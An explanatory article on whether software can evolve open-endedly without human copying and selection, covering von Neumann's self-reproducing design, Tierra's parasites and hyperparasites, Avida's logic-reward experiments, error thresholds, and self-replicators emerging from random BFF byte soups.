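# Can software evolve open-endedly without people copying and selecting it?

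## What would it mean for software to evolve on its own?

In digital evolution, computer programs leave copies, the copies differ, and some kinds of copy become more common than others. (Programmers also use "software evolution" in a different sense, to mean people updating a product from one release to the next.) In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself and pass on changes. In 1953, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, Nils Aall Barricelli became the first person to run evolution experiments on a computer. In most of the work since then, people or the code they wrote have done much of what nature does for organisms, such as copying and selecting. It is still an open question how much of this software could take over, and whether evolution would then keep going.

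### The conditions for natural selection

The best-known statement of what natural selection requires comes from the biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. It gives three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they reproduce. The last condition is slightly stronger than necessary, because only the trait has to be heritable, not the advantage it brings. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on, as the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*.

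Lewontin held that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so programs that meet these conditions may evolve too, even without genes or cells.

A made-up population of 100 programs has three variants. In each round, each A program leaves one program of its own variant, each B program leaves two and each C program leaves three.

| Round | A | B | C |
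|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 (90%) | 9 (9%) | 1 (1%) |
| 2 | 90 (67%) | 36 (27%) | 9 (7%) |
| 4 | 90 (29%) | 144 (46%) | 81 (26%) |
| 6 | 90 (6%) | 576 (41%) | 729 (52%) |
| 8 | 90 (1%) | 2,304 (26%) | 6,561 (73%) |

A variant's new share of the population is p′ = p·w / w̄, where p is its old share, w is the number of offspring each of its members leaves, and w̄ is the average number of offspring across the whole population. Every B program leaves two offspring in every round. The average starts at 1.11, so B's share grows at first. By round 5 the average has passed 2, and B's share shrinks from then on.

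If all three variants left two offspring each, the shares would stay at 90, 9 and 1 per cent. If each offspring's variant were random whatever its parent was, the shares would hover around a third each, however many offspring C left. But scarcity isn't necessary. Nothing runs out in this example, and Lewontin made the same point with two strains of bacteria in surplus broth, where the strain that divides faster takes over.

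Speed can do the work even when the number of offspring is equal. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases every individual splits into two, but one type does so every day and the other every two days. The first type grows by a factor of 2 per day and the second by √2, so the ratio between them doubles every two days. Generation time, the time from a replicator's start to its production of working offspring, is therefore itself something selection acts on. (A replicator is anything that leaves copies and whose features affect how many it leaves.)

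The made-up population stops changing once C has taken over almost completely, because selection only sorts the variants that already exist. Continued evolution needs new heritable variation, meaning differences between copies that are passed on when those copies are copied. Random copying errors are the familiar source, but Godfrey-Smith argues that the variation need not be random and could even lean towards improvement. This matters for software because one program can make targeted changes to another's code.

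### A description used twice

Self-replicating code is a program whose own instructions produce another working copy of it. An ordinary file doesn't qualify when it is copied, because the operating system does the copying and would copy a photograph by the same steps. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) remarks that copying a file is so easy that self-reproduction can look trivial. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) give a physical counterpart to file copying, red dye spreading through water, which nobody calls a self-replicating organism.

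There is a puzzle about how any machine could do this. To build a copy of itself it needs a plan of itself. If the plan is part of the machine, the plan must contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann escaped the regress by using one description in two ways. The machine carries a tape that describes its three working parts, and those parts act in order:

1. A copier duplicates the tape symbol by symbol, without interpreting it.
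2. A constructor reads one tape as instructions and builds a new copier, constructor and controller out of loose parts.
3. A controller, which has run the other two in turn, attaches the spare tape to the new machine and lets it go.

The tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because the copier duplicates it. *From Idea to Reality* compares the result to a huge Lego kit that can read, follow and copy its own instruction manual, which is also made of Lego.

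The double use also determines what offspring inherit. Random damage to the working parts usually just stops the machine from reproducing properly. A change to the tape is inherited, because the offspring is built from the altered tape and also carries a copy of it. A change to the description of the copier, constructor or controller will probably make the offspring sterile, but if the change is to the description of some extra device that the machine also builds, the line continues with a modified device. Von Neumann insisted on this capacity for heritable change partly because a growing crystal also makes more of itself, and hardly anyone would count that as self-reproduction.

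Von Neumann's detailed design was for a cellular automaton, a grid of squares in which each square changes state by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. One machine with its tape needed roughly 200,000 squares, and nobody ran a version on a computer until 1995. Software can be simpler because a self-copying program uses the same string of code as both the instructions the computer runs and the data those instructions copy. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, explains that this works because code is one-dimensional, so a program can copy itself by reading one element at a time. That strategy would not work in general in the two-dimensional grid.

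A system that can run any computation cannot necessarily sustain self-replication. Cotler and colleagues constructed such a system, a cellular automaton, and proved that it cannot sustain self-replication beyond the trivial kind. Its computing units halt as soon as they enter each other's territory, so no unit can pass information to another.

Researchers have not agreed on how to distinguish an object that builds itself from one that is copied. One proposal says an object builds itself if its numbers grow exponentially when its building blocks are plentiful. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) instead examines how information moves within the replicating system. The second approach seems more relevant to software, because a popular photograph could pass the first test even though people copy it.

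### Who copies and who chooses

Most practical work on evolving software uses genetic algorithms, not self-replicating code. Suppose an engineer wants a good wing shape and writes each candidate shape as a list of numbers. An outside program scores every list with a fitness function, a rule written in advance, and picks the high scorers. It then copies them with random changes, often mixing two parents, and repeats the process. The lists do nothing to reproduce themselves. A candidate that happened to contain a perfect self-copying routine would gain nothing, because nothing would run it to make copies. *Embodied artificial evolution* calls this a centrally orchestrated loop and contrasts it with systems in which reproduction is left to the individuals.

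A second distinction is between artificial and natural selection. In artificial selection, people choose what reproduces, either directly or through a rule they wrote. In natural selection, variants spread by surviving and reproducing in their surroundings, without anyone choosing them. A genetic algorithm uses artificial selection even when it runs unattended, because a person wrote its selection rule.

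Godfrey-Smith thinks this distinction has no theoretical importance within biology. The arithmetic supports this, since the table above would be the same if C left three offspring because a person liked it. The distinction matters here in practice because a breeder can change the criterion or stop. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the same distinction for AI systems in *Evolvable AI*, between "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from open surroundings.

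The ecologist Thomas Ray, whose 1991 system Tierra was a world of self-copying programs, wrote that "artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection", because organisms that reproduce themselves can find ways to exploit one another that no programmer would think to reward. Taylor, who quotes this passage, agrees only in part, because self-reproduction alone does not guarantee that programs will find new ways to interact. Their world must also allow those interactions.

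Programs can copy themselves while people still influence which ones spread. In Avida, a later relative of Tierra, programs copy themselves but reproduce faster if they solve problems the experimenters picked.

Ray wanted open-ended evolution, not just adaptation to a fixed problem. Open-ended evolution keeps producing new adaptations or kinds of organism without settling into a final state. If a population improves for a while and then changes only in ways that don't affect reproduction, its evolution is not open-ended, however long it runs.

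A system can meet the three conditions without evolving open-endedly, as Barricelli found early on. In the first version of his system, which he worked through by hand on graph paper, whole numbers sat on a strip of squares. The number 3 copied itself three squares to the right, and −3 copied itself three squares to the left. If two numbers landed on the same square, a different number appeared there. These rules gave the system reproduction, heredity and mutation. The strip could adapt and reach a stable state, but Barricelli complained that the numbers "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of other numbers, and got more interesting results.

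Eiben (2021) notes in *Real-World Robot Evolution* that most applications use evolution as an optimiser and stop it once a design is good enough, whereas evolution in nature is adaptation that never stops.

### Four jobs

"On its own" is too vague to test. It helps to split evolution into four jobs and ask, for any system, who or what does each:

- **Copying:** making the next working replicator.
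- **Varying:** introducing heritable differences.
- **Selecting:** settling which variants leave more copies.
- **Upkeep:** providing hardware, power and repair.

People, code they wrote, the replicator or its surroundings may do each job. Eiben published a smaller version of this test for robots, a two-by-two grid that classifies systems by whether people assist with selection and whether they assist with reproduction. Upkeep, the fourth job, needs its own entry because it is easy to forget. Von Neumann's design did all its own copying, but it had no supply of energy and no means of repair, so somebody else had to provide the upkeep.

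| System | Copying | Varying | Selecting | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Code people wrote | Code people wrote | Fitness function | People |
| Tierra | The program, with help from the simulator | Mostly random errors the simulator adds | Competition for memory and processor time | People |
| Virus | The host cell's machinery, directed by viral genes | Mostly copying errors | Surroundings, including the host's defences | Host cell |
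| Bacterium | The bacterium | Mostly copying errors | Surroundings | The bacterium, given food |

Most of the entries are mixed cases. A program in Tierra copies its own instructions, but Taylor points out that the simulator automatically gives each offspring the other things it needs to run, such as its registers (small stores for the numbers a program is working on).

Software can also take over the jobs from people one at a time. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI systems that design their own successors. In that model, people have no control over which designs an AI proposes, so they no longer do the varying. They still do the selecting, because they control the computers and decide which designs to run. Labeling such a system simply autonomous or not autonomous would hide which jobs people still do.

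### The objection that every program needs a computer

One could object that no program could evolve on its own, because people built the computer it runs on, pay for the electricity, and can stop the evolution by unplugging the machine.

Biology has a similar argument. According to *The social life of viruses*, Lynn Margulis and Dorion Sagan held that viruses are not alive, because they cannot maintain themselves and they reproduce only inside living hosts. Even if that is right, viruses clearly evolve, so something can evolve without being alive. Koonin, Dolja and colleagues (2021), in *Viruses Defined by the Position of the Virosphere within the Replicator Space*, treat them as one kind of replicator among others, even though viruses rely on their hosts for energy and molecular building blocks.

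Even a bare molecule can evolve. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman's group put RNA into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of building blocks. The RNA evolved even though it contributed little more than its own sequence. One mutant resisted a chemical that hinders RNA copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes; without it, both doubled every minute. The experimenters set up the surroundings, but they did not have to inspect the molecules and select the mutant themselves.

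No organism supplies everything for itself either, so needing an environment doesn't rule out evolving on one's own. A bacterium makes its own copying machinery but not its food, and von Neumann's machine worked in a world already stocked with parts. *The Multiple Paths to Multiple Life* accordingly treats autonomy as a quantity, measured by how much of the information in a system's past reaches its future independently of its environment.

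Part of the objection still holds. Unlike a host cell, which has no plans for the virus inside it, the owner of a data centre may have plans for the programs it runs, and can refuse to run them. Because software depends on people, they can steer its evolution, though they do not always do so and sometimes do so unintentionally. Suppose a security company deletes every copy of a self-copying program that it recognises. It wants none of them to survive, but the variants it fails to recognise can keep spreading, much as resistant bacteria do after an antibiotic. The company affects the population as part of its environment, and the variants that spread are not ones it would have chosen.

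## How does self-replicating code evolve once it is running?

Digital organisms are self-replicating programs that mutate and compete inside a simulated computer. Thomas Ray's Tierra started with a single digital organism that only copied itself. Some of its descendants soon lost the ability to copy themselves on their own, but they spread faster than the programs that still had it.

### The ancestor and the soup

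*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) called Tierra's memory the soup, which could hold 60,000 instructions. Each program occupied a block of the soup and had its own simulated processor. The simulator ran the processors in short turns.

Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, to debug the simulator, and gave it no features to help it evolve. It was 80 instructions long and copied itself like this:

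1. It searched for the patterns that marked its two ends, which told it where it lay in memory.
2. It subtracted one address from the other to get its length, and requested an empty block of that size.
3. It called its copying procedure. This was a loop that copied one instruction into the new block, took one off a counter, moved on to the next instruction, and stopped when the counter reached zero.
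4. It ran a "divide" instruction, and the simulator gave the new block a processor. The parent then requested another block and carried on.

The first copy took 839 steps (a step is one executed instruction), and each later copy took 813. The copying loop used nearly all of these steps, ten for each instruction it copied.

After about 400,000 steps, about 375 descendants of the ancestor had filled 80 per cent of the soup. This took around two minutes on the laptop Ray used for development. A routine called the reaper then began to remove programs. New programs joined the bottom of its queue, and the program at the top died, losing its processor and its claim on memory. A program moved up the queue when one of its instructions failed, and could move down by completing certain difficult ones. Old programs therefore tended to die first, though badly broken ones died sooner.

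The simulator also introduced errors. It flipped random bits anywhere in the soup, and it flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied. It occasionally made an instruction give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one, which could spoil a copy in progress.

When memory was full, programs competed for space and processor time. If every program got turns of equal length, shorter programs had an advantage because they had less to copy. Ray could cancel that advantage by making each program's turns proportional to its length.

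### Why random changes usually break code

Ray evolved programs on a simulated computer for three reasons. First, machine code that evolved on a real computer might become a virus that kept changing and was hard to eradicate, whereas a Tierran program is only data to the machine that runs the simulator. Second, a simulated computer can be moved to new hardware. Third, ordinary machine code is "brittle", meaning that hardly any of the possible programs work, so a random change almost always breaks the program. Ray thought this third reason might make the other two irrelevant.

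Numbers inside the code are a large part of the problem. If a mutation changes "jump to position 61" to "jump to position 29", the processor jumps to unrelated code. If a mutation inserts an extra instruction near the start, everything after it shifts by one place, and jumps to those positions miss their targets. Numbers also multiply the possible instructions. Redcode, the language of a game in which programs compete for control of memory, has ten commands, but by Ray's count it has about 10¹¹ different instructions once the numbers they carry are included.

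Ray borrowed two remedies from molecular biology. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, which makes it similar in size to the genetic code, with its 64 codons and 20 amino acids. None of the instructions contains a number. To get the number 4, a program must set a bit and shift it left twice.

The other remedy was to replace numeric addresses with templates, short patterns made from two instructions that do nothing, written here as 0 and 1. A jump followed by 0001 sends the processor to the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern. Ray compared this to the way one protein finds another by shape rather than by coordinates. If an insertion shifts the code, the pattern shifts with it and the jump still works. Of the ancestor's 80 instructions, 48 do nothing except form these patterns.

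Tierra also protected programs from being overwritten by letting each write only to its own block and the block it was filling. According to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, programs in an earlier system built by Steen Rasmussen overwrote their neighbours as they copied themselves, and populations quickly died.

Ray asserted that ordinary code is brittle but did not measure how brittle it is. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, a longer account of Tierra, Ray conceded that nobody knew which features of the design were essential, because the first design had worked. The evidence that Tierra's own language tolerates change is better. In *Tierra's missing neutrality*, Standish recorded the new genotypes (exact sequences of instructions) that arose in three sets of runs. About 7 per cent of them differed from their parent at a single instruction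 but behaved the same way when tested against other programs.

### From parasites to cheats

The first parasites appeared within a few million steps, and Ray traced one to a single flipped bit. The ancestor's copying procedure began with the pattern 1100. The mutation changed this to 1110, the pattern that marked the end of the program. A program with this mutation measured its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so it copied only the first 45 into its offspring and left out the copying procedure.

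Such an offspring could not reproduce alone. But Tierra only stopped programs from overwriting each other's code, so they could still read and run it. When the short program called for the pattern 1100, the search continued into neighbouring memory, usually for up to 200 to 400 instructions, and might find the copying procedure of a complete program. The short program was then a parasite, and its processor ran the host's code and returned. The host lost no processor time, and its only disadvantage was a faster competitor nearby. With 35 fewer instructions to copy, at ten steps each, the parasite saved about 350 of the 813 steps the ancestor needed.

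That advantage lasted only while hosts were common. As Standish describes it, parasites displaced their hosts until there were too few hosts for all of them, and then the parasites reproduced more slowly. Parasites with no host in range also produced errors, which moved them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

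Hosts then evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray placed one 45-instruction parasite between two 79-instruction programs, it reproduced a little and then died out, although the same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. Ray did not explain how the resistance worked, but its benefit is clear enough, because a host that parasites cannot use is no longer surrounded by faster competitors that depend on it. Programs of length 79 dominated some runs for long periods while parasites repeatedly failed to invade. Occasionally a 51-instruction parasite succeeded. The one Ray tested was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with seven new instructions replacing one old one. Fourteen other 51-instruction parasites failed against the same host.

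Other hosts evolved to exploit the parasites. Ray called them hyperparasites and examined one that differed from the ancestor at 19 instructions. The two most important changes were that its copying procedure never returned control to the program that had called it, and that after each copy it measured itself again and stored its own position and length in whichever processor was running the code. A parasite's processor that entered this code therefore went on to copy the hyperparasite. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) calls the first parasites' method informational parasitism and this one energy parasitism, because the hyperparasite took processor time. Using other programs' processors as well as their own let the hyperparasites leave more copies, and they drove the parasites extinct.

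The survivors were close relatives, and some came to depend on each other. One 61-instruction program could copy itself only when a similar program sat just before it in memory. Its jump back to the start looked for a pattern that occurred at the end of a program, so the processor jumped to the end of the preceding program and ran on into the start of this one. Ray thought this dependence made shorter code possible. These programs used patterns of three instructions instead of four, which helped make them 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor. Only eight different three-instruction patterns exist, so some had to serve two purposes, which worked because the programs could use their neighbours' code.

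A cheating program of 27 instructions then invaded. It sat between two cooperating neighbours, caught the processor as it passed from one to the other, and stored its own position and length in it. It gained processor time in the same way as the hyperparasites, with about a third of the code.

Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray started a community with hosts of 20 different lengths and switched mutation off. After 30 million steps, only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 types remained, including the parasite.

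Nobody programmed any of these relationships, but Ray's design made them possible. If programs had been unable to run each other's code, the mutation that created the first parasite would have been fatal.

### Selection without a fitness function

Ray left out a fitness function, a rule for choosing which programs to copy, because Tierra's programs copied themselves. Memory was uniform and processor time was shared fairly evenly, so the physical environment alone rewarded little except copying in fewer steps. Other programs added new pressures. Once parasites existed, programs benefited from resisting them, and parasites then benefited from getting around that resistance. A rule written at the start to reward efficient self-copying would have given the first parasite a score of zero, because it couldn't copy itself.

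Programs also became more efficient. The shortest self-copier to evolve had 22 instructions and made its first copy in 146 steps, 5.75 times faster than the ancestor. In other runs with the same settings, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions.

At the end of a run of 15 billion steps, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop, a technique human programmers call unrolling the loop. This reduced the number of steps needed to copy each instruction from ten to six. The program was 36 instructions long but requested enough memory for 72 each time it made an offspring. In that run Ray had made processor time proportional to the size of a program's block of memory, so the empty half doubled its share. Tierra had no fitness function, but people had still written the rules for sharing processor time, and programs evolved that exploited one of them.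 New kinds of program eventually stopped appearing.

### Avida and the rewards for logic

Avida, begun in 1993, gives each program its own memory. By default, no other program can read that memory or run code in it, which rules out Tierra's style of parasitism. The programs live on a grid, where each newborn takes over its parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it, killing the occupant. A program that reproduces faster therefore takes over more cells.

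In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used this world to study how evolution could produce a function that needs many parts working together. They started each population with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. In each program, 15 instructions did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. The simulator miscopied each instruction with a probability of 0.25 per cent, and it also inserted or deleted single instructions.

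Programs could earn extra processor time by reading 32-bit strings, performing a logic operation on them, and outputting the correct answer. The experimenters rewarded nine operations. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs' language had only one logic instruction, nand, which outputs a 0 only when both inputs are 1. EQU needs at least five nand instructions, along with the instructions that move data between them. The shortest version the experimenters could write by hand had 19 instructions.

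The two easiest operations each doubled a program's processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Because the rewards multiplied together, a program that performed all nine operations got about 34 million times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performed none.

Each population ran for the equivalent of nearly 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. The experimenters also tried withholding some of the rewards:

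| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

Populations rewarded only for EQU tried more genotypes than those rewarded for all nine operations, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million, so a lack of attempts does not explain the bottom row. No single mutation to the ancestor could produce even the simplest operation, so EQU was many changes away, and programs that had made some of those changes gained no advantage. When simpler operations were also rewarded, selection preserved code that later programs could reuse to perform EQU. No particular simpler operation was necessary, since the 360 populations in the middle row covered all 36 ways of withholding one or two of the simpler rewards, and EQU evolved at least once under each.

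Lenski and colleagues reconstructed one successful line of descent in full. EQU first appeared at the 111th step at which an offspring differed genetically from its parent. Of those steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness (the expected rate of reproduction) by less than 3 per cent, but two reduced it by more than half.

One of those two mutations came immediately before the one that produced EQU. It destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, one of the two easiest operations, and only two programs ever carried that genotype. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, the experimenters reversed it in the first program that could perform EQU, and EQU disappeared. In five of the 23 successful populations, a harmful mutation came just before EQU arose, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it. A search that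 rejected every harmful mutation would have missed those routes.

EQU built heavily on what had evolved before it. The first program in the reconstructed line to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. The simpler operations also needed 22 of those 35.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. This is a good answer to whether complex functions can evolve. It helps less with whether software could evolve without people, because in this experiment people chose to reward logic operations and set larger rewards for harder ones. Without those rewards, something else would have to make the intermediate steps advantageous.

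### How many copying errors are too many

Copying errors supply the variation, but too many of them erase the improvements that selection has accumulated. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen described a limit on the error rate. The type that reproduces fastest keeps its place in the population if the rate is below this limit, but is lost among its own faulty copies if the rate is above it.

A simple model shows where this error threshold lies. Suppose the best type leaves s offspring in the time every other type leaves one. Its code has L instructions, and each has a probability u of being miscopied. An offspring is an exact copy only if all L instructions are copied correctly, which happens with probability (1 − u)^L. This is the copy fidelity, the share of offspring that are exact copies. The best type therefore leaves s(1 − u)^L exact copies of itself on average.

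When the best type is rare, the average program in the population leaves about one offspring. The best type's share then grows only if

s(1 − u)^L > 1.

This condition ignores the rare mutation that recreates the best type. Solving for u gives u < 1 − s^(−1/L), and this limit is close to (ln s)/L when it is small. For an 80-instruction program with a twofold advantage, u must be below 1 − 2^(−1/80), or about 0.9 per cent.

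As the best type becomes common, the population's average rises, and growth stops when the average reaches s(1 − u)^L. The best type's share settles at (s(1 − u)^L − 1)/(s − 1). With L = 80 and s = 2:

| Error per instruction (u) | Copy fidelity | Exact copies left by the best type | Its eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 1.85 | 85% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 1.34 | 34% |
| 0.8% | 53% | 1.05 | 5% |
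| 1.0% | 45% | 0.90 | 0% |

The maximum tolerable error rate falls as code gets longer. At 800 instructions with the same advantage, it is about 0.09 per cent. A lineage that accumulates useful code must therefore copy itself more accurately, gain a larger advantage from the extra code, or tolerate more of its errors.

The model is crude because it treats every mutant as equally bad. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* notes that most work on the threshold makes this assumption, and that both the threshold's position and its existence depend on it. Harmless mutations raise the limit, since only the instructions that matter count towards L. If only 15 instructions matter, as with the copying code in the ancestor of the EQU experiment, a program with a twofold advantage would survive an error rate of up to about 4.5 per cent. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers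 and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes crossing the error threshold from going extinct. Past the threshold, a population loses its best type but can carry on with worse ones. It goes extinct when lethal mutations wipe those out too.

Tierra behaved roughly as the model suggests. Ray tried eight mutation rates while selecting for short programs. When copying errors affected half or all of the programs in each generation, the genomes would "melt", in Ray's word, and the community often died. Programs improved fastest when errors affected one in four. Parasites and hosts of different lengths coexisted best at even lower rates, around one in eight or one in sixteen.

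Two long runs ended in a way that fits the formula well. Ray did not change the mutation rate as the programs grew longer, and both communities died soon after the most common program lengths rose from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. For a type with a twofold advantage, the formula's limit at those lengths is between 0.05 and 0.1 per cent per instruction, and Ray's usual rate of copying error was between 0.04 and 0.1 per cent. The twofold advantage is a guess, so the match may be partly coincidence. In one community, the last programs could produce only sterile offspring, which meets Bull and colleagues' definition of extinction.

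Programs can also get below the limit by becoming shorter. *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* reports early experiments with a 59-instruction ancestor, in which programs came under intense pressure to shrink once the error rate reached about 1 per cent. Most populations survived error rates that should have been too high for the original length. Under that pressure, programs tended to shed code before evolving the ability to add numbers, the task that was rewarded.

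### Who did the four jobs

| Job | Tierra | Avida |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The program, sometimes with a neighbour's code | The program |
| Varying | Random errors from the simulator, plus careless copying by parasites | Random errors from the simulator |
| Selecting | Competition among programs, under Ray's rules for processor time and death | Competition for cells, with extra speed for tasks the experimenters chose |
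| Upkeep | People | People |

Tierra's programs came to produce some of their own variation. Once parasites were present, the population could evolve even with all the simulator's errors switched off, because parasites moved pieces of code between programs. To study a community without evolution, Ray also had to require that offspring match their parents exactly. In Avida, the experimenters set the rate at which instructions mutate during copying (*Evolution of genome size in asexual populations*, 2015).

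The selection is harder to classify. Nobody in either system inspected the programs and chose which should reproduce. Tierra is closer to natural selection because a program's success depended heavily on the other programs around it. The EQU experiment is closer to breeding because the experimenters decided in advance which achievements to reward and by how much. Even there, a program could reproduce without performing any logic operations, and the experimenters relied on mutation to produce programs that could perform them.

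People also wrote the first replicator in both systems, although later experiments have produced self-copying programs that nobody wrote.

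## Can self-replicating code arise without anyone writing it?

Self-replicating code can arise without anyone writing it, at least in simulation. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a simulated world with random bytes, ran short strings of them as programs that could overwrite each other, and found that self-copying programs often appeared and took over. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares this result to earlier work on Barricelli's numbers, and also mentions Amoeba, a 1996 system in which Andrew Pargellis evolved programs made of assembly-like instructions.

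### A soup of random bytes

The main experiment used 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The simulator repeated three steps:

1. It picked two programs at random and joined them end to end.
2. It ran the resulting 128 bytes as a single program, which could rewrite any part of itself, until the program stopped or the simulator had read 8,192 characters.
3. It cut the string in half and returned both halves to the soup, with whatever changes they now contained.

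One epoch is a round of such pairings across the whole soup. The simulator also occasionally changed a byte at random. It never scored or copied a program.

The programs were in BFF, a variant of a deliberately awkward programming language called Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are BFF instructions, and the simulator skips the others, so a random program contains two or three instructions on average. The instructions control two heads, each pointing at one byte. Some instructions move a head by one place, some increase or decrease a byte by one, and some copy a byte from one head's position to the other's. A pair of brackets makes a loop that repeats until the first head points at a zero.

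Suppose a program begins with the instructions "copy", "move the second head back" and "copy". Both heads start on the first byte, so the first copy changes nothing. The second head then moves back one place and wraps around to the last byte of the joined string, which belongs to the partner. The second copy overwrites that byte with the program's first byte, a copy instruction, which the partner keeps when the simulator separates the two programs.

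A loop can copy a whole program. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give an example in which each pass moves the second head back, copies a byte and moves the first head forward. The first pass copies the first byte to the partner's last place, the second pass copies the second byte to the place before it, and so on. After 64 passes the partner contains the program backwards. This program is a palindrome, so the backwards copy is identical to the original and can copy itself onto its next partner.

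The soup changes before any full replicator exists. In *Computational Life*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, two of the researchers, Ettore Randazzo and Luca Versari, showed a run that began with every byte value about equally common. After a few thousand interactions, some values each made up about 2 per cent of the soup, five times their original share. Instructions useful for copying became common, probably because a soup with many copy instructions makes more of them. The instructions that add or subtract one became rarer, perhaps because they tend to scramble the code around them.

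### How often replicators took over

It is hard to tell whether a single program is a replicator, because it might copy only part of itself or put the copy in the wrong place. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore measured what they called the high-order entropy of the whole soup. This is the soup's Shannon entropy per byte, which depends only on how common each byte value is, minus its compressed size in bits per byte.

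A random soup has an entropy of 8 bits per byte and barely compresses, so its score, the entropy minus the compressed size per byte, is about zero. A soup of identical bytes also scores about zero, because both its entropy and its compressed size are about zero. But if every program were a copy of one program made of 64 different bytes, the entropy would be 6 bits per byte and the compressed size would be close to zero, giving a score of almost 6. As a check, the researchers gave each starting byte its own tag, which was copied along with the byte. The number of distinct tags fell sharply when replicators spread.

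By this measure, replicators took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 epochs. The share was roughly the same without background mutation, and about 50 per cent when the experimenters also fixed the pairings. Programs changing each other's code therefore produced enough variation for replicators to take over, even without background mutation.

Only 3 in 1,000 short runs ended in a takeover by a replicator, so the starting soup seldom contained one that could take over quickly. Seeding the soup with a replicator raised the figure to only 22 per cent.

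### Finding a replicator and spreading it

High-order entropy shows when replicators have taken over, but not when the first one appeared. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a group that includes two of the 2024 researchers, introduces a detector for individual replicators. The detector runs a program beside random noise, then runs the resulting copy beside fresh noise, and continues for five generations in several parallel chains. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are reliably preserved.

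They then compared the soup with plain random sampling:

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, with the frequencies the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

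(The value 64 helps because two heads 64 places apart point to the same position in the two programs.)

Interaction in the soup was about six times better than blind guessing at finding replicators, but sampling from a mix of bytes with more instructions was better still. Gradual mutation also beat the soup when the replacement bytes came from the most favourable mix. The comparison is a little unfair to the soup, because the people who designed the best mixes knew which bytes were instructions. Even so, it undermines the idea that interaction is especially good at finding replicators.

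The work of Knierim and colleagues also undermines an explanation that Agüera y Arcas gave in an essay for Nautilus. He argued that replicators arise through symbiosis, when short bits of code that each help to produce more code combine into something that copies a whole program. Knierim and colleagues tested this by cancelling any interaction that joined pieces of copied code beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, only somewhat more slowly under tight limits, but they no longer took over. Even with all copying blocked, a replicator arose in 40 per cent of very long runs, just through adding to and subtracting from bytes.

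A replicator does need to interact with other programs to take over, because it needs somewhere to write its copies. In BFF, chance can produce the first replicator, and natural selection begins once it can overwrite its neighbours. This process is less like a gradual assembly of parts than the essay suggests.

### Why the language matters

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also saw replicators arise in Forth, a language people use for real programs, and in the machine code of two 1970s processors, the Z80 and the 8080. In the Z80 runs, the first replicators copied themselves through the stack, an area of memory for temporary storage. Later ones used the processor's built-in instructions for copying a block of memory.

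No self-replicators arose in the researchers' experiments with SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less. SUBLEQ can compute anything the other languages can, and the researchers wrote a working replicator in it by hand, but it took 60 bytes. A variant of the language allowed a 25-byte replicator, and none arose there either. The obstacle is different in the cellular automaton that Cotler and colleagues constructed, where nothing beyond trivial replication is possible.

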